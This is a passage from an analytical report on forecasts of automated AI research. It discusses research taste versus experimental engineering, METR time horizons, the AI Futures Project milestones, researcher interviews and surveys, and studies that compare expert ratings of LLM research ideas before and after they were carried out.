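# Research ideas and experimental engineering in forecasts of automated AI research

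## The parts of AI research and the milestones forecasters use

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work people now do to build better AI systems: thinking of experiments, coding them, running them and deciding what to try next. Forecasters watch for it because a system that could do all of this might greatly speed up the development of its successors. Many researchers expect machines to take over research taste last. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before any results are in. But the part people find hardest may not be the part machines do worst, and experts in one 2024 study rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Having novel ideas is different from knowing which ideas are good, though, so it is hard to ask which part machines will take over last without first dividing research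 into its parts.

### One project from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a team at an AI company wants a method that lets a language model process long documents with less computation. The model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In a step called attention, it compares each token with the others to determine which are relevant to it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion.

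Somebody has already chosen to work on long documents rather than put the same people and machines into cleaner training data. The team then considers three proposals. Each token could look only at its near neighbours, a small learned selector could pick the 500 other tokens most likely to matter to each token, or the model could compress older text into summaries. The team can test only one of these properly. It picks the selector, on the hunch that the other two would lose a definition on page 2 of a contract that matters on page 90. With 500 comparisons per token, the ten billion pairs shrink to 50 million, not counting the selector's own computation.

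Someone then has to write the selector, fit it into the training program and make it fast on the company's chips. The team trains two small models on the same data, one with the selector and one with ordinary attention. The first run crashes because it runs out of memory. The second gives results that look too good, and after a day of searching, an engineer finds an indexing error that gives the model access to the next token at each position, which it is supposed to predict.

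After the bug is fixed, the new model is much faster and nearly as accurate on average, but it misses facts that occur only once, early in a document. The selector may be causing this, or the model may be too small. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the team tuned the training settings for the new method and left the old one at its defaults. The team can repeat the runs, let the selector pick more tokens, try a larger model or drop the idea.

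A real laboratory has many such projects going at once. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sketch a typical month in which the big training run takes most of the computing power and a number of teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs, and ideas that do well go on to larger tests. The team in the example would therefore have to decide several times whether to continue, and each further test would use more computing power.

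### Four kinds of work

Proposing the three methods was *research ideation*, which means producing candidate questions, hypotheses and methods. Backing the selector and putting long documents ahead of cleaner data took *research taste*. Writing the code, setting up the machines, and running and debugging the experiments was *experimental engineering*. Deciding whether one run was enough, whether the comparison was fair and when to give up took *in-project judgement*.

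Researchers rely on taste before they have results, and on in-project judgement once they have results that are partial, noisy and sometimes wrong. The two are easy to confuse, but a researcher can be good at one and bad at the other, for example by picking a promising idea and then staying with it for months after the evidence suggests it won't work.

*Execution* means carrying an idea through to a result, including both the engineering and the decisions made along the way. One word for both is useful because they are hard to separate. If the team reports that the selector failed, an outsider often cannot tell whether the code was bad or the team stopped a week too early. The two also overlap during the work. The indexing slip, for example, raised no error message and was found only because someone doubted a good result.

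It is also useful to separate research ideas from experimental engineering because much of the engineering consists of verifiable tasks, whose success a program can score against a metric fixed in advance, such as whether the code runs, or runs faster with the same output. Nobody can write a comparable check for whether to drop the selector. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It has a useful test for when to split a task further, which is whether machines might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. The paper aims to be especially fine-grained where taste comes in, as in the decision to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree so much about taste.

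Forecasters mostly use a coarser division. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, calls the second part "research taste" and includes learning from experiments in it. This sense of taste is wider than the one above because it includes some ideation and a good deal of judgement during projects. When these forecasters call taste a bottleneck, their claim therefore covers more than models choosing poor ideas.

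### The time horizon

The time horizon is a widely used measure for the engineering part. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps it up to date. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because it is the length at which METR predicts the model will succeed 80% of the time.

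METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, meaning a language model equipped with tools so that it can act over many steps, and runs the agent six times on each. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

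$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $P(t)$ the agent's predicted chance of success, $h$ the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives $t=h/4^{1/\beta}$. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is then one hour if $\beta=1$ and only 15 minutes if $\beta=0.5$.

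The curve has only these two parameters, so the 80% figure is not really a second measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve flattens.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone; agents usually finish much sooner. An employer can't necessarily hand over every eight-hour job to such an agent. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR compares its timed professionals to a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project. The meaning is less clear for very long horizons. In a January note, METR said that its tasks, which at that time involved no back-and-forth with a person, could not settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon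 could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none.

For the attention project, the main limit of these figures is that they come from self-contained, well-specified tasks with automatic scoring. Making a selector twice as fast without changing its output would fit well in that suite, but finding out whether selectors are a good idea would not. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, including one in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's own staff to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

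### Three milestones

The dates in forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on how the milestones are worded. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The exact wording of the AI Futures Project's three main milestones is therefore important.

The *superhuman coder* (SC) milestone comes from AI 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) counts a company as having one when 5% of its computing power is enough to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents, each taking half an hour to do a job that takes its best engineer 15 hours. Kokotajlo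 and Lifland count human researchers instead of research engineers, which could make the bar higher. In both versions, the coding tasks are "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization".

The *automated coder* (AC) replaced the SC as the headline milestone in the AI Futures Model of December 2025. AIs reach this milestone if a leading AI company could give them 5% of its computing power, remove all its human coders, and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC more simply as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project keeps that idea and describes the SC as "similar but somewhat stronger". The AC definition does not require 30-fold speed or a 30-fold headcount.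 Human engineers could still be useful once the AC exists, because the definition compares AIs alone with people alone and does not cover how much the two could do together.

The *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) milestone covers the whole job of AI research. AI 2027 defines a SAR as a system that can do the work of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. The AI Futures Model dropped both multipliers. Its SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, bring as much research taste to a project as a full staff of human researchers who were all as skilled as the best of them.

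The definitions apply to the attention project as follows. "No" means that the milestone does not require the step, though a system that reaches the milestone may still be able to do it.

| Step | Kind of work | SC | AC | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing long documents as the question | Research taste | No | No | Yes |
| Proposing three methods | Research ideation | No | No | Yes |
| Picking the selector | Research taste | No | No | Yes |
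| Writing the code | Experimental engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running the training | Experimental engineering | Yes | As far as software engineers do it | Yes |
| Debugging | Experimental engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the results | In-project judgement | No | No | Yes |
| Changing course | In-project judgement | No | No | Yes |

Not all the work in the debugging row is clearly coding. Fixing a crash caused by lack of memory plainly is, but suspecting a result because it looks too good is close to reading the results, and the definitions don't make clear which of the two it counts as. Either way, a company could reach both coding milestones without having automated execution.

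### Why the order matters

Suppose the attention project takes ten weeks: five of coding and debugging, three of waiting for the machines, and two of thinking and discussion. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the coding part about 100 times faster. The five weeks of coding would then take a couple of working hours, but the project would still take a little over five weeks, about half the original time. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise argue that waiting for experiments and deciding on the next one would become the bottlenecks.

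The company can use its spare coding labour to prepare many more experiments, but it cannot run them all. Suppose it has the machines for 20 small runs a week and its agents have 2,000 ready. Its experiment throughput, the rate at which it can run experiments, stays at 20, and someone has to choose which 20. If one in 20 of those produces a useful result, the company gets one useful result a week; if one in four does, it gets five on the same machines. Taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, therefore matters more when code is easy to produce.

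If AI systems develop research taste late, people will still choose which research to pursue. This is the main case in *Takeoff Forecast*, where elite human scientists direct large teams of agents that carry out their plans. Research speeds up, but the scientists' attention and judgement still limit it, possibly for years.

If AIs develop good research taste early, the period of human direction will be short or never happen. The AI Futures Model lists the quality of AIs' taste when the AC arrives among the main factors that determine the time from AC to SAR, along with the speed-up from automated coding and the rate at which taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one. They argue that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and that a great engineer and a great scientist may share the same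 habits of planning and of noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, although their definition does not require it. An SC with median taste would still have to improve to match the best researcher.

Some forecasts do not distinguish research taste from software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the two as one skill, so its author presents it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast AI improves afterwards.

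In-project judgement could also be the only skill that lags, and the milestones have no separate name for this case. Agents might code the selector in an afternoon and choose well among the three methods, but fail to see that the comparison was unfair. These agents would be past the AC but short of the SAR, and a person would have to check their conclusions before the company started a larger run based on them.

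## What researchers and forecasters say is hardest to automate

The evidence that researchers expect research taste to be automated last is mostly indirect. The most detailed source is a set of eight interviews from 2024. The larger surveys asked about whole jobs, coding or long research projects, so we can only infer their respondents' views on taste.

### Eight interviews

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports on one-hour interviews he conducted for Epoch AI with eight AI researchers and engineers. He invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. Three worked at large AI companies or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. He asked about their daily work and how they expected AI to change it over the next five years, to about 2029.

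Six of the eight researchers stressed how much depends on planning and hypotheses. One said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, but planning and choosing hypotheses seemed to take little time, though Owen inferred this from their descriptions rather than from time logs. A decision can be crucial without being difficult, so choosing a topic may be considered hard partly because a bad choice has serious consequences.

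All eight interviewees expected engineering to drive automation over the five years, and thought coding and debugging would be easier for AI than forming hypotheses or analysing results. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the shorter web version, Owen concludes that they differed mainly about when AI would take over engineering. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which they said could cover half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest help, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

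So far the two optimists look closest to correct. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded one of those companies, Anthropic, and the people he meets are not a random sample. Still, he was writing less than two years into the five-year forecast period, and most of the interviewees had expected much less automation.

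Owen also asked about obstacles to automation. The table lists each obstacle, how many people raised it, and how many of them expected it to shrink substantially within five years. The last column sorts the examples by the kinds of work defined earlier.

| Obstacle | Raised by | Expected to shrink | An interviewee's example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a method failed, and nobody knows whether to blame the method or the code | Experimental engineering |
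| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | Getting a model's score from 75% to 80% by any means that work | Research taste and in-project judgement |
| Long context | 3 | 1 | Making use of a whole code repository, beyond merely taking it in | Experimental engineering |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Finding the right abstraction for low-level code on AI chips | Mostly experimental engineering |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Inventing training methods that work only at large scale | Research ideation, some engineering |

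Only open-ended planning is plainly about taste, and half the people who raised it expected AI to get much better at it. Owen's category of novelty is partly about engineering, since it includes know-how that rarely gets into papers, such as dealing with faults in large computing clusters or working out a chip's design to write faster code for it.

Owen puts high-level planning and analysing results among the harder research tasks to automate, and writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easier ones. He puts planning and prioritising experiments in a middle group marked "unclear", because the interviewees disagreed about how formulaic that work is. Prioritisation is the task on his list most like choosing the selector in the attention project. The interviews therefore support the view that coding will be automated before ideas and interpretation, but they don't establish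 that taste, in the sense of choosing among experiments, will come last.

One of the test tasks that Owen showed the eight interviewees closely resembled the attention project. An agent had to replace ordinary attention with a sparse version, much like the selector, then retrain and evaluate the model. Five interviewees thought that agents capable of such work would speed up AI research significantly. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Another thought such work took only hours or days of a project lasting several months, and argued that writing the code yourself is part of understanding an experiment nobody has done before. If so, a researcher who hands over the coding may also become worse at interpreting the results.

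### Surveys of jobs and tasks

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues answered at least one question, about 15% of those contacted. A subset of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do whole occupations better and more cheaply than people, in particular truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the estimated date for AI researcher was the latest of the four.

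This is the closest thing to a large-sample version of the claim, but it is inconsistent with the answers of other respondents, who estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The combined forecast for AI researchers is later, even though an AI researcher's job consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations", and could not explain it. People apparently give later dates when they picture a job. One of the two wordings of the AI researcher question was also the question respondents skipped most often, though about 90% of those who saw it answered.

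The survey also asked about individual tasks, which are closer to the separate parts of research. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six included replicating a published machine-learning study and producing a new one. The new study had to be good enough for a leading conference, but the AI would be given "a one sentence description of a research question", so it would not have to choose the question. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this later than replication but earlier than the whole job of an AI researcher. Respondents may have placed the job later because choosing questions is difficult, or because of the same job-versus-task effect.

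These answers date from October 2023, and at least one already looks too cautious. Respondents gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could fine-tune an open language model (train it further) to improve its performance on a benchmark fixed in advance. According to Clark, by March 2026 agents fine-tuning small models were getting about half the improvement that human researchers had achieved.

### What forecasters expected, and what has happened since

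*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The panel consists of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. One question asked for the highest accuracy that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

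After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the level forecast for 2030 almost immediately. A commenter on the post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the experts still badly underestimated it.

Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI compared an earlier set of forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a suite of day-long machine-learning engineering tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

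All these forecasts concern tasks that a program can score. The other results the Institute highlights from its panel are about hiring, company valuations and data centres. A tendency to underestimate progress in coding is therefore only weak evidence that people also underestimate progress in taste.

In a smaller pilot that did cover open-ended research, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose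 to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%.

In contrast, both groups thought they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench. Many of them already expected such scores by 2027, so this is not evidence that they considered engineering unimportant or open-ended research the real obstacle. One participant argued that RE-Bench failed to capture novelty and open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence. At least some of the forecasters' opinion is therefore based on what the same eight people said, so the two sources are not fully independent.

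### Two arguments about taste

Another argument for taste being automated late is that it is hard to train, whether or not people find it hard. The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes taste and having ideas as things "we don't really know how to train for". To learn which ideas are good, a model would need to see how they turn out, and those outcomes are few and come long after the idea. By contrast, a company can produce many examples with clear labels or rewards for writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. It can also record what its own researchers type and train models to imitate them.

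This argument implies that research judgement will be automated later, not never, since the essay also predicts that companies will train models on the whole loop from idea to result. It also implies that some judgement within projects should be automated along with the engineering. The essay's list of trainable tasks includes pinpointing anomalies in data and checking code for suspicious logic, the skills that uncovered the indexing error in the attention project.

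Clark agreed in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubts that automated AI research needs many of them. He says the field mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Research intuition helps people choose which settings to vary, but he thinks a machine can take over that choice too. He also thinks that if current trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new ideas. He gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

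Clark's case is stronger for ideation than for taste. Even if he is right that AI research needs few radical ideas, researchers still need taste to choose among ordinary ones. For example, a team whose system breaks when scaled up may have five ordinary fixes to try but only enough computing power to test one properly. His point about varying settings applies here, but automated search works best when each trial takes little computing power, and trials at the largest scale take a lot. His early signs of AI creativity come mainly from mathematics and computer science, which he acknowledges may be unusually suited to machines.

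### Hard for people, late for machines

Good research taste is rare, and people usually acquire it over years of working with someone who already has it, so companies compete for the few who do. Its rarity among people doesn't mean machines will acquire it last, because how hard a skill is for a machine to learn depends largely on the training data and on how quickly and accurately someone can score the machine's attempts.

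Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also expected AI to master some tasks that people find hard before others that people find easier. They expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, within ten years, but to take longer to be able to install the wiring in a house, although far more people can do that than win the Putnam.

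Writing low-level code for AI chips is a similar case within AI research. Its difficulty for humans would have been a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Few engineers write such code well, and one of Owen's interviewees used it in 2024 as an example of how far models were from the necessary depth of reasoning. But a program can check whether the code is correct and how fast it runs, and Clark gives this ease of checking as a reason the work is unusually suited to AI.

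The two rankings should agree when what makes a skill hard for people also leaves machines short of data or feedback. Slow results do both. If each project takes ten weeks, a team learns only about five times a year whether it backed the right idea. A company with a hundred such teams gets about 500 results a year, many of them unreliable because bad code can make a good idea fail. By comparison, an agent that can test chip code once a minute gets 1,440 results a day. Unwritten knowledge has a similar effect, because a model trained on published text can't watch an expert at work as an apprentice can. Recordings of researchers at work would reduce that disadvantage.

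The rankings of what is hard for people and what is hard for AI should differ when people struggle because they have too little time or memory. A researcher finishes perhaps a few dozen projects in a career and reads a small part of the literature. A model can train on far more papers than anyone could read, and a company can pool the results of all its teams. Published papers are a skewed sample, though, because they cover ideas that worked much more than ideas that failed.

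Progress in engineering may change the order in which research skills are automated. Once agents write the code, a company can test more ideas sooner, and a model could learn research taste from the results. Computing power limits how far this goes. Small experiments can also mislead, and a model that learned its taste from them would learn to reject methods that work only on large models. The interviewee who raised novelty had in mind training methods that never worked on small models and now work on large ones.

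Models may therefore acquire some parts of research taste earlier than others. A small run can show in a day or so whether the selector should pick 500 tokens or 1,000, and a model could practise on thousands of such choices. It may take months and a large training run to find out whether to work on long documents or on cleaner data. If feedback matters most, models should learn to make the small choices soon after they learn the engineering, and the large ones much later. This would fit the views of Owen's interviewees, who disagreed about detailed planning but mostly saw high-level planning as hard to automate.

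## Expert ratings of AI research ideas, before and after the experiments

All eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought forming hypotheses would be harder for AI than writing code. That same year, three researchers at Stanford University tested whether a language model could already come up with good research ideas. Experts rated the model's proposals as more novel than those of working scientists. When the same team had people carry out some of the proposals, the model's advantage disappeared.

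### A contest on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, limited the contest to new ways of prompting language models, which means changing a model's instructions without retraining it. A famous example is asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Such projects need little computing power, which suited the team because it already planned to have people carry out the ideas. The team took seven topics from conference announcements: bias, coding, safety, multilingual models, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty.

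The team recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) through Slack, Twitter and a conference. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both but never reviewed their own. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

For every topic that a writer chose, the team also took an idea from its AI system, so the human and AI ideas had the same mix of topics. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. For each topic, it searched for up to 120 related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas. For each idea, the system received ten of the papers, the titles of its earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

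The model still repeated many ideas. Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and discarded any idea too similar to an earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were left. The share of new ideas fell as the model wrote more, until almost every additional idea was a repeat. A laboratory trying to get better ideas just by asking for more would have reached this limit quickly.

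The model then ranked the remaining proposals in a five-round tournament. In each round it compared pairs of proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. The team had tested the method on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading conference. When shown an accepted and a rejected paper, the model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

Reviewers saw three groups of 49 ideas. Human writers came up with one group, and the model generated the other two. One of the model's groups contained the ideas it had ranked highest, and Chenglei Si, the first author, picked the other by hand. Only 17 ideas were in both of the model's groups.

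Readers can often recognize an AI-written proposal by its style, so all the proposals followed one template and a language model rewrote them in one style. Si checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. The 79 reviewers did not know who or what had written each proposal. They wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each.

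| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. It stayed significant whether the team treated each review as a separate result, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared the scores that the same reviewer gave to both kinds of idea. The results for the other scores were weaker. For the ideas that the model itself selected, the lead in excitement was no longer significant once the team averaged the reviews of each idea. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

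A lead of 0.8 points is also modest. The average AI idea scored between 5 and 6 for novelty. On the form the team used in its next study, which closely matched this study's form, a 5 meant that the differences from earlier work were very incremental, and a 6 meant that there was probably enough originality for a new paper.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with feasibility (0.10). They still complained about practical problems in the AI proposals, such as vagueness about implementation, unsuitable datasets and the omission of obvious comparisons. One proposal involved retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. Reviewers found the human ideas more incremental but better grounded in existing knowledge in the field.

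The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them in half, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and measured how often the other half's scores agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024, whose reviewers could see the results of the experiments.

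### Carrying the ideas out

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to turn the proposals into finished projects. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team then randomly assigned each of them an idea without revealing whether it came from a person or an AI. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, completing 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. One of the others stopped because the proposal was too vague to carry out, and the rest dropped out for personal reasons.

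Each participant had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent about 100 hours each and received $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets or comparison methods, but not the core idea. Fifty-eight new reviewers then read the papers and the code, again without knowing whose idea each one was, and wrote 181 reviews.

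The table gives each group's average score before and after the experiments, with the change in brackets. The p-values show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value, difference between the changes | p-value, difference between the final scores |
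|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 (−0.01) | 5.78 → 4.73 (−1.05) | 0.025 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 (+0.08) | 5.65 → 3.90 (−1.76) | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 (−0.05) | 6.00 → 4.13 (−1.88) | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 (−0.63) | 5.38 → 3.41 (−1.98) | 0.004 | 0.175 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on every measure in the table except novelty. That test is weaker because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about how good AI ideas are. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is unclear from the data whether they were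 worse.

The AI and human ideas both averaged below 4 overall, a score that meant "Ok but not good enough" on the review form. Scores also varied widely within each group. Among eight projects that the team selected at random to publish in full, the five AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0 overall and the three human ideas between 3.0 and 5.3.

### One idea that failed

The lowest of those eight scores went to an AI idea called Differential Confidence Mapping, which was meant to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that about 80 of every hundred answers given with 80% confidence would be right. The proposal was to write easier and harder variants of many questions, then repeatedly ask the model which question in a pair it was more confident of answering. The model's choices would produce a map of the questions, and a new question's place on the map would determine how much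 to adjust the model's confidence.

The researcher who received this idea built it and tested it on GPT-4o against two standard methods, one of which just passes the model's stated confidence through a fitted curve. At its best overall setting, the map had the same accuracy as this simple method (81.4%) and a slightly larger gap between confidence and accuracy (0.006 against 0.004). The map was better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, scoring 0.8 against 0.5 and 0.7 for the standard methods, but its score fell to 0.6 after a small change to one setting.

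The reviewers' novelty score for the idea rose from 6.0 to 6.3, but their effectiveness score fell from 5.0 to 2.3 and their overall score from 5.3 to 2.3. Si and colleagues published these scores without the reviewers' comments, but the low marks are easy to understand given the results, because the method took a lot of extra work and gained very little over a simple curve.

The formula suggests a more specific reason. The researcher adjusted the confidence with

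$$c_{\text{new}}=c_{\text{old}}-e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map and $\alpha$ is a setting. With $\alpha=1100$, the correction is 0.33 at a distance of 0.001 but only about 0.00002 at a distance of 0.01. Unless a question was almost on top of one already on the map, the method left its confidence practically unchanged. The formula also takes the most confidence away from the questions closest to the map, which seems backwards if the map is supposed to show where the model is reliable.

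The researcher came up with that formula, because the model's proposal had only suggested adjusting confidence according to the "local confidence landscape". A better formula might have rescued the idea. The proposal could also be at fault for leaving out the step everything depended on. Owen's interviewees described the difficulty of telling a bad method from bad code with AI agents, and the same difficulty arises with human researchers.

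### What the fall in scores means

In the second study, people carried out all of the AI and human ideas, so the study does not measure how well AI systems can code or run experiments. Experts who read the AI's proposals rated the ideas higher than experts who saw the results did, so the ratings of the proposals had overstated how good the ideas were.

The team had some evidence on that question from 2024, when it built an agent to test ideas automatically. The agent's code ran, but it often skipped or changed steps in the proposed method or the baseline. Si and colleagues concluded that such results could be misleading and used human researchers for the next study.

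Poor work by those researchers is unlikely to explain why scores fell more for the AI ideas. They spent fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones (94 against 113 on average), but they were somewhat more familiar with the topics of the AI ideas. Reviewers also gave the AI and human projects almost the same scores for how faithfully the paper followed the proposal, and the same average score for code quality.

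Changes to the experiments don't explain much of the drop either. Six AI proposals had called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these judges with an automatic one to save money. One reviewer of the original proposals had been excited by the human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six proposals, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

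They think the main reason is that reviewers look at different things once there are results. Reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and many assumed it would. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict," then said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. With a finished paper, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison.

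This explains lower scores in general, but it doesn't explain as well why human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Perhaps the human writers had already dropped ideas they suspected would not work. That would be an example of research taste, and it would fit the reviewers' impression that people sometimes chose safe ideas over exciting ones. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

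Luck probably made the fall in the AI ideas' scores look larger than it was. Across all the ideas in the 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 5.1, when the reviews of each idea are averaged first. The AI ideas that people later carried out had averaged 6.0, and the human ones only 4.8. Because the ratings are so noisy, unusually high scores tend to fall when the ideas are rated again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if the ideas haven't changed. Measured from the averages for all the ideas, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.3, a difference of a little over 1 point instead of the reported 1.8.

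Even for the human ideas, experts' ratings of the proposals were a poor guide to how the ideas turned out. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for the 19 human ideas and −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas. The small samples make these figures very imprecise, but they provide no evidence that an expert can predict much about the result from half an hour with a proposal. This is weaker evidence about human research taste than it may seem, because a scientist choosing her own team's next experiment knows far more about the problem than a reviewer of an anonymous proposal.

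A smaller study found a similar weakness in judging ideas by their text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the text preferred the untested version, and being able to look up related papers did not prevent this.

### Objections to the two studies

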